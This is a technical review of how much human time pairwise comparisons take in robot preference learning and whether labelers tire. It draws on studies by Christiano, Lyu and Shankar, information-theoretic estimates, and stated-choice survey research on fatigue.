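# Comparison fatigue and the time cost of human feedback in robot learning

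## What a pairwise comparison asks of a person

Preference-based reward learning is a family of methods for teaching a robot what people want it to do. In a pairwise comparison, a person watches two examples of robot behaviour and picks the better one. A learning program uses the answers to estimate which kinds of behaviour people favour, then trains the robot to match. Answering takes no technical skill, but each answer gives at most one bit of information and takes from a few seconds to most of a minute, so a useful data set can take hours of repetitive work. Comparison fatigue is the worry that people get worse at this work, or less willing to do it, as the hours go by.

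### One comparison, start to finish

In *FARPLS*, for example, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) simulated a robot arm that picks one of six cans off a table and places it in a bin on a second table. The labeler, the person who answers, sees two video clips of this task side by side. Each clip lasts up to eight seconds and shows one trajectory, the recorded sequence of the robot's states and actions. The labeler can play the clips together or separately and then clicks a button to mark the better one. The system stores that answer as one label.

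Deciding which clip is better is harder than recording the choice. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had each labeled 36 pairs on a plain version of this interface. All of them put either safety or efficiency first, but many struggled to turn that priority into a rule for choosing. One participant initially treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed the robot could not pick it up again. He changed his priorities after finding that the arm could push a can over and still grab it. Another missed a small collision between the can and the table. Participants also cared about some things that video does not show, such as contact force.

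Interfaces differ in the answers they allow. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) let labelers choose the first clip, the second clip, "equally good" or "unable to compare". Their program counted "equally good" as half a vote for each clip and discarded the "unable to compare" answers. Labelers in *PAWS* (2026) had to pick one clip. A labeler who sees no difference then has little choice but to guess, and the data don't distinguish that guess from a real preference.

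### Why robot learning relies on comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error to score well on a reward function, a formula that rates its behaviour. The people who write these formulas leave things out. In the running example of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer named Alice rewards her robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. She didn't think of lava when she wrote the reward, so the reward doesn't account for it, and the robot drives straight through lava.

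The problem also appears beyond toy examples. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines systems in which language models write and revise the reward code. Of 67 policies (programs that pick the robot's actions) trained to make a simulated humanoid walk or crawl, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. A scripted policy that hopped while facing backwards earned a comparable score. Another policy, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. The only raters were two of the paper's authors, but the force is a measurement and does not depend on their judgment.

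Comparisons might not have caught that last failure. The raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark score on simple manipulation (0.78) but only weakly on the assistive tasks (0.36). *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* attributes the weaker correlation to quantities that are hard to see, such as contact force. A labeler comparing two clips would also have trouble seeing them.

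Instead of writing a reward by hand, a person can also demonstrate the task. Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) write in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that this often disappoints, because even experts find it hard to steer a robot with many joints and because what people demonstrate tends to differ from what they prefer. Some behaviours are nearly impossible to demonstrate. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which they answered themselves in under an hour.

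Numerical scores are hard to keep consistent, since a seven given at the start of a session may not mean the same as a seven given an hour later. In the experience of Christiano and colleagues, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially for robot movement. Verbal scales have a similar weakness because, as *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) points out, people mean different things by a word like "slow". A comparison needs no scale because the answer is, as *No Free Checker* (2026) puts it, a relative judgment. When Christiano and colleagues trained on simulated answers, comparisons worked much better than scores for robot control, but neither was consistently better on Atari games.

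### From labels to behaviour

The labels train a reward model, a function that predicts how much people will like a robot's behaviour. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run in parallel. The first runs the current policy on the robot to produce trajectories, and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the policy to collect more predicted reward. The second cuts short clips from the trajectories and sends pairs of them to the labelers. The third refits the reward model to all the labels collected so far, and the first uses the updated model to continue training the policy.

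Because the robot's behaviour changes as it learns, people have to keep providing labels throughout training, at times that depend partly on the machine. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, using simulated answers, the results were poor. On the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

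Nobody labels every possible pair, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clips. The 30 trajectories in Lyu and colleagues' main study already make 435 pairs. Researchers usually fix the number of comparisons for each round of training, as *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) describes.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting a reward model requires a rule that connects scores to answers. Most of these methods use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choice that dates from 1952. If clip A has a total reward of R_A and clip B a total reward of R_B, the probability that a person prefers A is:

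P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

Recent work on physical manipulation, such as *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), still uses this formula. The probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. It is 50% when the difference is zero and climbs towards 100% as the difference grows. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's labels as probable as possible under the formula.

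Suppose the arm carries the can along almost the same path in clips A and B, and A is better by 0.2. Under the formula, about 55% of answers would favour A. If the arm also knocked over two other cans in clip B, and this made A better by 2, about 88% of answers would favour A.

The same two numbers can be used to work out how much the program learns from one answer. Suppose it correctly estimates the size of the difference between the clips but gives each an even chance of being the better one. With the clearly different pair, one answer for A raises the estimated chance that A is better from 50% to 88%. With the near-identical pair, which is harder for the labeler to judge, one answer raises it only to 55%. To reach 88% on that pair, the program would need ten more answers for one clip than for the other. Because the answers split almost evenly, that lead would take about 76 answers on average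 to build.

This happens in practice because some methods for choosing questions tend to produce near-ties. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, give the example of a robot learning how fast it should reach for a plate. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is possible, so the program splits the range in half by asking the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The answer should in theory rule out half of the possibilities, but the person cannot tell the two clips apart.

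The model is a known simplification. Christiano and colleagues found that people make mistakes even when the difference is huge, so they assumed that 10% of answers are random. That lowers the 88% above to about 84% and caps agreement at 95%. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) notes that the standard model doesn't explicitly account for what the person pays attention to. The model also has no term for how long the person has been working, so the five-hundredth answer of an afternoon counts as much as the first.

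### Where the time goes

Response time here means the time from when a comparison appears to when the labeler answers. In that time, the person watches the clips, decides, and enters the answer. The total time for a comparison also includes the time the program takes to prepare the pair beforehand.

Preparing the pair can be the longest part of a comparison. Biyik and colleagues timed a program that searches for the most useful next pair after every answer. It took between 36 and 146 seconds per pair on average, depending on the task. When the program prepared ten pairs at once, the average fell to about 3 seconds per pair, partly because the two versions searched in different ways. The person answering has to wait while the program prepares the pairs, but published figures do not always include this time. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, subtract loading time from labeling time, which is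 sensible for comparing two interfaces but understates how long people spent on the task.

Robot clips take longer to compare than still images because the labeler has to watch them, sometimes to the end, to know whether the can went into the bin. Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1 to 2 seconds, and their contractors took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer, presumably including the time spent watching. For longer clips, evaluation time grew roughly in proportion to length. Very short clips saved less time than their length would suggest, because labelers needed a while just to understand the situation. Single frames were even less efficient, since matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons.

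Motion can be shown in a still image. *CRED* (2026), for example, draws each trajectory as arrows over a scene, so there is no video to play. This suits questions about which route to take but seems less suitable for questions about jerky movement or a hard landing.

Deciding is difficult to time separately because people start to make up their minds while they watch. Entering the answer is usually one click and takes very little time, but it can take longer for people with limited use of their arms. Shankar and colleagues studied ten such adults, all with paralysis, who completed about 41 comparisons in half an hour, or 44 seconds each. That figure doesn't separate the time spent watching from the time spent physically answering, which would need different remedies.

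### Slow, bored, tired or inconsistent

Studies of labeling often conflate slowness, boredom, fatigue and inconsistency. Slowness means that each comparison takes a long time. Boredom is a loss of interest, which can set in within minutes and need not affect the answers. Fatigue, as used here, is a decline in willingness, alertness or answer quality caused by continued work. Inconsistency means giving different answers to the same comparison on different occasions.

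Shankar and colleagues write that comparisons "induced severe fatigue", and support this with the count of 41 comparisons in half an hour and with participants' high ratings of their own effort and strain. The count shows that comparisons were slow, and the ratings show that people found the work hard, which is important in itself. But a single rating at the end cannot show that anyone became more tired or performed worse as the session went on. The participants may well have been exhausted, but showing it would take measurements from early and late in the session.

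Lyu and colleagues also don't clearly separate fatigue from boredom and inattention. They report, under the heading of mental fatigue, that three of their 12 interviewees felt bored and mentally exhausted. Their system uses consistency as a proxy for both attention and fatigue. It occasionally repeats an earlier pair, and if the new answer differs from the old one, it shows a message asking whether the labeler feels tired.

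Under the Bradley-Terry model, even a perfectly rested person who compares two clips that differ by 2 will give the same answer twice only about 79% of the time, and for clips that differ by 0.2 the figure is barely above 50%. In the main study by Lyu and colleagues, labelers on the conventional interface also repeated their earlier answer 79% of the time. The match is a coincidence, but a repeat rate like this is not by itself evidence of tiredness. People also change their answers because they have learned something, as the participant with the knocked-over can did.

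### One user or a labeling team

How much this matters depends on who is answering and why. In one common setting, a single user teaches a robot their own preferences with a few tens of answers, sometimes fewer. Participants in *CRED* answered six comparisons per task, and participants in Bıyık and colleagues' *Asking Easy Questions* answered 30. So few answers can be enough because the reward model is small. It is typically a weighted sum of a handful of features that an engineer chose in advance, such as speed and distance to obstacles, so the answers only have to determine the weights.

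In the other setting, a labeling team trains a neural network that has to find the relevant features itself, which takes hundreds or thousands of labels. Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, mostly from paid contractors. *PAWS* pooled 50 comparisons from each of ten people to get 500 labels per task.

When a robot learns a separate reward for each user, disagreement between users can reflect real differences in what they want. Biyik and colleagues had ten users teach a simulated robot to toss an object. Some wanted it in the near basket and others in the far one, so the program was right to learn a different reward for each person. When a team's labels all train one reward model, the same disagreement acts as noise. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason human labels did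 slightly worse than simulated ones on most Atari games.

When a labeler gets tired, a team can give the next batch to someone who is rested, but a user teaching a robot how close it may come to her wheelchair has to answer the comparisons herself, because the robot is learning her preferences.

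## Estimating how many comparisons and how many hours are needed

A rough estimate of the time that a set of comparisons will take is a simple multiplication:

total time = number of comparisons × seconds per comparison

At 4 seconds each, 100 comparisons take less than 7 minutes. At 44 seconds each, they take an hour and 13 minutes.

It's easy to underestimate both the number of comparisons and the seconds each one takes. The count should cover every question the person answers, including repeats that check consistency and answers the program later discards, such as "unable to compare". The time should include watching the clips and waiting for the next pair to appear.

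### How much one answer can tell the program

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A comparison with two possible answers carries at most one bit, and less when the program can already predict the answer. If the program assigns an 88% probability to the person picking clip A, even a perfectly reliable answer provides only about 0.53 bits on average. Adding a third option such as "equally good" raises the maximum to about 1.58 bits, which is reached only when all three answers are equally likely.

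Mistakes lower the ceiling. Suppose a labeler gives the wrong answer at random in a share e of comparisons. After each answer, the program still doesn't know whether that answer was one of the mistakes. The size of this remaining doubt, in bits, is the binary entropy of e:

H(e) = −e log₂(e) − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An answer therefore carries at most 1 − H(e) bits. H(e) is 0 when the labeler never makes a mistake and 1 when half of the answers are wrong, which makes them no better than coin flips. Even low error rates reduce this limit considerably, to 0.71 bits at a 5% error rate, 0.47 bits at 12% and 0.28 bits at 20%.

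An error rate of 12% is plausible for robot clips. It would account for the 79% repeat rate on the conventional interface that Lyu and colleagues tested, because two answers match when both are right or both are wrong (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79, if errors are independent). The estimate is rough. A labeler who misses a collision once may miss it again, which would make the true error rate higher. Some mismatched answers may also come from labelers changing their minds rather than making errors, which would make it lower.

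Slowing down can be worthwhile if it reduces errors enough. Halving the error rate from 12% to 6% raises the ceiling on information from each comparison from 0.47 to 0.67 bits, so a labeler could spend about 40% longer on each one and still provide as much information per minute.

### An example with 18 robot settings

Suppose a person has to choose among 18 settings for an assistive robot, each with a different combination of features such as speed and distance. The number of comparisons depends on what the person needs to find out. The totals below are calculated, and the times assume 44 seconds per comparison, the pace of the paralysed adults studied by Shankar and colleagues.

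| Goal | Formula for n settings | Comparisons for 18 settings | Time at 44 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 153 | 112 minutes |
| Rank all the settings | at least log₂(n!) | at least 53 | at least 39 minutes |
| Find only the best one | n − 1 | 17 | 12 minutes |

The ranking formula comes from counting the possible orders. There are 18! (18 × 17 × … × 1) ways to order 18 settings, or about 6.4 quadrillion. In the worst case, each answer rules out no more than half of the orders that are still possible. Narrowing 6.4 quadrillion orders down to one takes 53 halvings.

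This is a lower bound, but a simple procedure comes close to it. The program keeps a sorted list and compares each new setting with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the remaining half, and so on until it finds the right place. For 18 settings, this takes at most 59 comparisons.

Finding the best setting takes far fewer comparisons. Every other setting has to lose at least once, and each comparison produces one loser, so 17 comparisons are necessary and sufficient for 18 settings.

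These estimates assume that the person never makes a mistake. With a 12% error rate, each answer provides at most 0.47 of the roughly 52.5 bits needed for the ranking, so the person must make at least 112 comparisons, which takes 82 minutes. At an error rate of about 17%, the minimum rises to 153 comparisons, the total number of pairs. At higher error rates, asking about every pair once would not provide enough information to determine the order reliably.

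The real number is probably higher still, because people make most of their mistakes on settings they like about equally, and a full ranking has to put those settings in order.

Mistakes also make it harder to find the single best setting. If the 18 settings compete in a knockout tournament, the best one has to win four or five comparisons in a row. If the person judges each comparison correctly 88% of the time, its chance of winning them all is only 53% to 60%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that chance to between 82% and 85%, but triples the work to 51 comparisons, or 37 minutes. This improvement assumes that the person's mistakes are independent, which is doubtful when they see the same two clips three times.

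### When preferences have no consistent order

The two goals in the table that need the fewest comparisons also assume that preferences are transitive, meaning that a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. This lets the program work out the third answer without asking. If the person might instead prefer C to A, the program can't infer any answer from the others. It then has to ask about all 153 pairs, and there may be no best setting to find.

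Shankar and colleagues did not want to assume transitivity, so the pairwise method in their study required 153 comparisons. Participants completed about a quarter of them in the time allowed.

It's less clear how often people's preferences about robots are circular. Shankar and colleagues describe human preferences as frequently intransitive. Their example is a user who prefers fast robots to slow ones and silent robots to talkative ones, but strongly dislikes a robot that is both fast and silent because it might startle them. Speed and silence interact here, so a program can't score them separately and add up the results. But the user could still rank all four combinations in a consistent order, which is all the ranking formula requires.

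Random mistakes can also look like circular preferences. If a person has a consistent ranking but gives the wrong answer 12% of the time, about 11% of all groups of three settings will look circular. With 18 settings, that is about 86 of the 816 possible groups. It would make sense to repeat some of the comparisons in those groups before giving up on a ranking.

### When the program learns features instead

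Most robots have far more than 18 possible behaviours. When the reward model is a weighted sum of a few features, the number of comparisons needed depends on the number of features rather than the number of behaviours.

Canal, Massimino and colleagues prove a version of this in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*. They place items on a map with d dimensions and represent a person's taste as a point near the items that person likes. Each comparison indicates which of two items is closer to that point. They show that the number of comparisons any method needs grows at least in proportion to d times the logarithm of the required precision. This bound doesn't depend on the number of items.

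Canal and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of comparisons for one of their methods. It includes a second term that grows with the square of d and shrinks as answers become more reliable, so noisy answers could add many comparisons when there are many features. These results describe how the number of comparisons grows but don't give a specific number to plan for. The tests used 40 simulated answers at a time about a collection of foods, with no robots or real people.

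In *CRED*, simulated users taught a program their preferences for three simulated robot tasks: landing a spacecraft, carrying coffee across a cluttered table with a robot arm, and planning a delivery route. The learned rewards reached a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones within 4 comparisons for the landing and 10 for the table. For the delivery route, the correlation ended at 0.91 after around 16 comparisons.

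No comparable formula exists for a neural network that has to learn its own features, so developers rely on trial runs. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 350, 700 and 1,400 simulated labels. With 700, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success.

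A budget based on simulated labels needs to allow for human error. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, depending on the robot task. On Atari games, human labels often did about as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. A project that needs 700 simulated labels may therefore need as many as 1,400 human labels.

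On the robot tasks, human labels clearly beat simulated ones only for a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. Good instructions may therefore reduce the number of labels needed, although each result with human labels came from a single training run.

### How long a comparison takes

Few papers on preference learning for robots report how long people took to answer. The table below gives times calculated from three that do.

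| Study | Who answered | What they watched | Seconds per comparison | What the clock included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, main experiments | Mostly contractors | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | 3 to 5 | Average time to respond |
| Christiano and colleagues, backflip | The researchers | Clips of 1 to 2 seconds | Under 4 | Total time for 900 comparisons |
| Lyu and colleagues, interview study | 12 people | Full runs of a robot arm moving a can | 26 | Total labeling time for 36 pairs |
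| Lyu and colleagues, main study, conventional interface | 21 people | Full runs of up to 8 seconds | 12 | Labeling time without loading |
| Lyu and colleagues, main study, interface with added information | 21 people | Full runs of up to 8 seconds | 16 | Labeling time without loading |
| Shankar and colleagues | 10 adults with paralysis | Videos of a robot preparing a meal | 44 | Total time on the task, including videos |

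The slowest figure is roughly ten times the fastest, but the studies used different clips, tasks, labelers and timing methods, so the gap can't be attributed to any one cause. Even the two studies by Lyu and colleagues, which used much the same task and a similar basic interface, produced averages of 26 and 12 seconds. The 12-second average excludes loading time and comes from a longer session, in which people sped up with practice.

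Clip length probably explains much of the range. Christiano and colleagues had people compare short clips, while earlier research had them compare whole trajectories. They collected about 100 times as many comparisons as that research with less than 10 times as much human time, so each comparison was at least 10 times faster on average. Short clips don't suit every task, however, because they can show whether a robot is walking smoothly but not whether it finished setting the table.

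Labeling time also varies widely between people. In the interview study by Lyu and colleagues, the fastest participant labeled the 36 pairs in 6 minutes and the slowest took 22, or about 10 and 37 seconds per pair. A schedule based on the average would have been too short for the slower participants. The safest way to estimate labeling time for a new project is to time a few of the intended users on the actual clips, though people usually get faster after the first few pairs.

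Labeling takes up only part of a session. Participants in the main study by Lyu and colleagues spent an average of 23 or 31 minutes labeling, depending on the interface, but the whole appointment lasted between 90 minutes and two hours. The rest of the time went to instructions, loading, a questionnaire and an interview. A company collecting labels could skip the interview, but it would still have to pay for the time spent on instructions and loading.

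### The human hours behind two projects

The best-known time budget in this field comes from Christiano and colleagues (2017), who report that their experiments with human labels each took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. The lower figure fits the robot tasks, since 700 labels at 3 to 5 seconds each take 35 to 58 minutes. Elsewhere they give a minimum of 15 minutes, but that would leave only 1.3 seconds per label. The upper figure is for Atari games, where 5,500 labels in 5 hours is 3.3 seconds each, close to the fast end of the range. At 5 seconds each, they would have taken more than seven and a half hours.

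They also compared labor and computing costs. Five hours of work at the US minimum wage came to about $36, while a day of training on a rented machine cost about $25. They argued that because these costs were already similar, reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

That argument depends on each label taking a few seconds and on labelers earning the minimum wage. It doesn't apply to a user with paralysis, whose time and energy are limited regardless of the hourly wage.

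The five hours of labeling were spread over training, which took about a day for an Atari game. The program requested labels less often as training went on, with the hourly rate falling by about half each time the total training time doubled. The second hour of training therefore needed about as many labels as the third and fourth combined, and most of the labeling came early. In practice, contractors labeled at uneven rates, and one who departed from the usual schedule caused irregular progress on one of the robot tasks.

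More recent work with physical robots involves longer and more complicated behaviour. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a robot arm learned to plate a piece of toast, set a table, fold a pair of shorts and put a cube into a chosen bowl. For each task, people compared 239 to 325 pairs of videos and answered several questions about each pair, such as which run was faster and which was more careful. The researchers also trained robots on ordinary comparisons, in which people chose only the better run overall, and collected 800 to 1,625 of these per task to get a similar number of labels.

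For the shorts, matching the number of labels would have taken about 2,390 separate comparisons. The researchers stopped at 1,336 because the full number would have been "prohibitively costly".

Answering several questions about one pair was about 1.85 times faster per label, based on the published labeling speeds, because people only had to watch the videos once. That ratio doesn't give total hours, but the figures from Lyu and colleagues allow a rough estimate. At 12 to 26 seconds each, the 5,253 ordinary comparisons across the four tasks would take about 17 to 38 hours. The true figure may well be higher, because setting a table takes longer to watch than moving a can.

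The extra hours brought little benefit. Robots trained on 1,109 ordinary comparisons across the four tasks succeeded 33% of the time on average, and robots trained on all 5,253 succeeded 34% of the time. Results improved on three tasks but got worse on the fourth. With only 20 trials per task, these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that collecting more comparisons can't make up for asking a question that people find hard to answer. For example, one run might drop the toast while the other picks it up with the robot's gripper instead of the spatula, and it isn't obvious which is better overall.

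### How the cost limits research

Because human labels are slow to collect, researchers often replace people with simulated labelers, programs that answer comparisons from a known reward function. Christiano and colleagues tested five variations of their comparison method on simulated robots, with five training runs per variation and 700 labels per run. That comes to 17,500 labels for a single robot task. At 4 seconds per label, a person would need more than 19 hours to provide them.

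*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies people who supervise a robot and take control too late. Its review of earlier work says that most robotics research on learning from human preferences uses a known reward function instead of real people because of the cost. The exceptions it mentions are small demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg. It cites four papers in support but doesn't give a count of the studies that do this.

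Zhu and colleagues also warn that these simulated labelers always give the same answer to the same question, which can make it harder to learn what people want. The more immediate problem for a time budget is that learning from a labeler who never makes a mistake takes fewer questions. Some simulations do include mistakes, so it's worth checking which kind of simulated labeler produced a published number.

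Other recent papers support the claim only in part. *CRED* follows the pattern fairly closely, with 10 simulated users in its main experiments and a smaller test with 25 people afterwards. In the earlier *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) similarly had 100 simulated people answer 20 questions each before they brought in 10 real participants. But people supplied the labels for the physical robots in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* and for the tasks in *PAWS*. Research on the experience of labeling, such as that of Lyu and colleagues, also needs real people. A handful of papers can't establish what most researchers do, especially when several stand out because they studied people, but these papers do show that human labels are more than an occasional extra.

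When researchers recruit people, they tend to ask each person few questions. *CRED* used six per task, and *Asking Easy Questions* used 30. Participants in the study by Habibian and colleagues answered eight in each interaction with the robot, or 48 over three tasks and two methods. Concern about fatigue can also affect which methods researchers test with people. *CRED* compared only three methods in its user study "to avoid participant fatigue" and left out a fourth that had performed much like one of the others in simulation.

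Six answers may be too few to show what a method can do. In the human study in *CRED*, the median correlation between the learned and intended rewards was 0.97 for the tabletop task but only 0.78 for navigation, which had needed around 16 questions in simulation. The researchers had also told participants which behaviour to prefer, so the study didn't measure how many questions people need when they are still working out what they want. Six or eight questions at a time also reveal little about how people would cope with the hundreds of comparisons that larger reward models require.

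## What repeated comparisons do to people

Few robotics researchers have studied how comparing clips affects the people who do it. The two most informative studies had only 12 and 10 participants, and neither measured whether answers got worse during a session. The evidence on that comes from other fields, mainly surveys about travel and consumer choices, and is more reassuring than the robotics papers suggest.

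### The difficulties labelers described

The 12 people in the interview study by Lyu and colleagues were 19 to 28 years old and rated their familiarity with robotics at 1.9 out of 5 on average. They took an average of 15.4 minutes to label the 36 pairs. They then watched a recording of their screen and described what they had been thinking at each point (retrospective think-aloud). An interview followed, and two researchers independently sorted the transcripts into themes.

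Lyu and colleagues group the problems under three headings and list the participants who mentioned each one. Counting those participants gives the following totals:

| Difficulty | People (of 12) | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Forming criteria | 10 | Not knowing what the robot can do, or what counts as a long path |
| Missing details | 8 | Overlooking a small collision, or not understanding how the arm works |
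| Keeping focus | 6 | Boredom and exhaustion, or no information about progress |

The two most common difficulties don't come from repetition. A labeler who has seen only two clips can't tell whether the arm's path in either is unusually long, but has a fair idea after seeing twenty. Some of the least reliable answers may therefore come at the start of a session, whereas fatigue would make the later answers less reliable.

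Of the six people who struggled to keep focus, three were bored and exhausted, and one of these three called the work "incredibly tedious". The other three wanted to know how far they had got, how good their labels were, or whether the robot was improving. Many participants kept asking how many pairs were left.

The clips themselves may have caused some of the tedium. Nine clips make 36 pairs, so each clip came up eight times, and every clip showed the same simple task. More varied clips might have held people's attention for longer than a quarter of an hour.

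In their abstract, Lyu and colleagues write that people may experience mental fatigue when they have many pairs to compare, "causing their label quality to deteriorate". The interviews can't establish this, because no pair appeared twice to allow a consistency check and the labels had no correct answers to be compared with. The interviewers also asked participants, who had worked for 15 minutes, what further problems people might face if they had to label more pairs, which invites predictions about fatigue.

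### Half an hour of comparisons with paralysis

Shankar and colleagues make the strongest claims about fatigue. Their participants were ten adults with partial or complete paralysis from conditions such as stroke, spinal cord injury and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). They averaged 48 points out of 91 on a standard scale of physical independence. They scored close to the maximum on the cognitive part of the same scale, so any difficulty with the task probably didn't come from trouble understanding it.

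Participants watched recorded videos of a mobile robot that fetched objects in a kitchen and brought them to a user in a wheelchair. The aim was to learn how fast each person wanted the robot to move, how often it should announce what it was doing, and how much distance it should keep. Every participant tried three ways of expressing these preferences, in an order that varied from person to person. This within-subjects design compares each person with themselves, which prevents differences between people from distorting the result.

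| Method | What participants did | Average time | Amount completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Chose a level for each behaviour in seven situations | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Spoken or written feedback | Watched the task in phases and commented freely | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparison | Chose between two versions of the robot's behaviour | 30 min (time limit) | 41 of 153 comparisons (SD 2) |

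Shankar and colleagues also had participants rate each method on the NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. Comparisons scored worse than spoken or written feedback on every scale, but with ten participants, the size of the difference is uncertain.

Participants also spent half an hour on comparisons but only about six minutes on spoken or written feedback. Most people would probably find 30 minutes of anything more demanding than six, so the ratings don't show whether comparisons were burdensome in themselves or because there were so many. At 44 seconds each, a person could answer eight or nine comparisons in six minutes. *CRED* used only six per task, but these participants didn't rate a session that short.

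The method also asked about every pair instead of using active query selection, in which the program picks each comparison by how informative the answer is likely to be. Even without active selection, finding only the best of 18 settings would take a reliable labeler about 12 minutes at this pace. Shankar and colleagues argue that active methods would still demand too much of people with motor impairments, but they did not test one. Their results are a good reason not to ask people with paralysis to compare every pair, but a much weaker reason to avoid comparisons altogether.

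Shankar and colleagues also write that severe fatigue ended the comparisons early, but they had set the 30-minute limit themselves to prevent extreme fatigue. The limit was a sensible precaution, especially as fatigue is a recognised symptom of ALS. It also means nobody knows how many comparisons people could have managed before they had to stop.

The small spread in that count suggests a cause other than tiredness. A standard deviation of 2 means most participants completed between 39 and 43 comparisons, or one every 42 to 46 seconds. Their physical abilities varied widely, so fatigue would probably have slowed some much more than others. In the interview study by Lyu and colleagues, where people could control the playback, the slowest participant took almost four times as long as the fastest. The pace here was most likely so uniform because everyone had to watch videos of about the same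 length.

The best evidence of actual fatigue in the study comes from one person, who gave spoken or written feedback right after the comparisons and rated it much more effortful and frustrating than the others did. Shankar and colleagues describe this as fatigue carried over from the comparisons. Their explanation is plausible because tiredness should persist when the task changes, whereas boredom should lift. But lingering irritation would have the same effect, and one person's ratings aren't enough to tell the two apart.

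If a method wears out its users, that is a reason to change it. But Shankar and colleagues didn't measure how accurate or consistent the answers were, so their study isn't evidence that fatigue produces bad training data.

### Why response times can't settle it

Response times are the easiest thing to record in a labeling session, and people often get faster as they go, as the labelers did in the later 42-person experiment by Lyu and colleagues. People may speed up with practice, as they settle on their criteria, learn which moments of a clip matter and stop replaying the rest. They may also speed up because they no longer care about the task, which also leads them to stop replaying clips and perhaps not watch them to the end.

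These two explanations have very different consequences for the reward model. Suppose a labeler starts with an error rate of 12% and takes 16 seconds per comparison, then speeds up to 10 seconds. The limits on information per answer from the previous section give these rates:

| Situation | Seconds per comparison | Error rate | Most information per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the session | 16 | 12% | 1.8 bits |
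| Later, faster through practice | 10 | 12% | 2.8 bits |
| Later, faster through disengagement | 10 | 30% | 0.7 bits |

The response times in the last two rows are identical, but the practised labeler can provide about four times as much information as the disengaged one.

Slower answers are just as hard to interpret. Tired people may take longer to decide, but so may people who have noticed something new to check or are comparing two nearly identical clips. Extremely short response times are the main exception. If the arm drops the can in the sixth second of a clip and the labeler answers in the third, the drop can't have influenced the answer.

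To tell practice from disengagement, researchers also need a measurement based on the answers themselves, such as whether they match the person's earlier answers or other people's. Economists and language researchers have collected such data for longer than roboticists.

### What choice surveys found

A stated-choice survey asks people to choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a slow, cheap route to work and a fast one with a toll. Economists use the answers to estimate how much people value each feature, much as a robot's learning program estimates the weights in a reward. They have also worried for decades that people might stop concentrating after the first few questions.

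Much of that worry goes back to one 1994 study in which Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found that answers became noticeably more random over a survey with up to 16 choices. Daly later re-examined the question with Hess and Hensher, using more data, in *Not bored yet* (2012), which analysed five surveys from Britain, Denmark, Australia and the United States, with about 7,000 respondents in total and eight to 16 choices per person.

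Their method adds the term that the Bradley-Terry model lacks. For a choice between two options, it multiplies the difference in reward by a number, α, that can change with the position t of the question in the survey:

P(A over B at question t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_t (R_A − R_B)))

The first question has an α of 1 by definition. A lower value later means answers depend less on the options and more on chance. If α fell to 0.5, for example, a difference of 2 would produce the expected answer 73% of the time instead of 88%. A rising α suggests people are learning how to do the task. As Hess and colleagues acknowledge, this measure can't separate fatigue from boredom, since both make answers more random.

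Each person saw the survey questions in a random order. Otherwise, a survey with its hardest questions last would appear to show fatigue even if everyone stayed alert. Hess and colleagues doubt that most earlier studies randomized the order.

α showed no clear downward trend in any of the five surveys. In two of the three American samples, under the simpler of the two models, answers even appeared to become more reliable after the first question. Allowing α to vary made almost no difference to the estimates of what people would pay for a shorter trip.

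Other effects can look like fatigue. Among 1,725 non-commuters in a Danish sample, α dropped sharply between the first question and the second, then partly recovered. On the first question, so many people picked the option on the left that travel time had no statistically detectable effect on their choice. Because that habit is easy to predict, the model treated those answers as unusually reliable, and reliability seemed to drop when people began to consider the options properly. Robot clips are also usually shown side by side, so the first few answers in a labeling session may have the same bias.

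Some preferences also changed during a survey. Respondents to the British rail travel survey became more sensitive to time, cost and safety, to different degrees, as they went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that people may have been discovering what they wanted. When the same thing happens to a robot's user, early and late answers will conflict, and a reward model that weights them equally will treat the change as noise.

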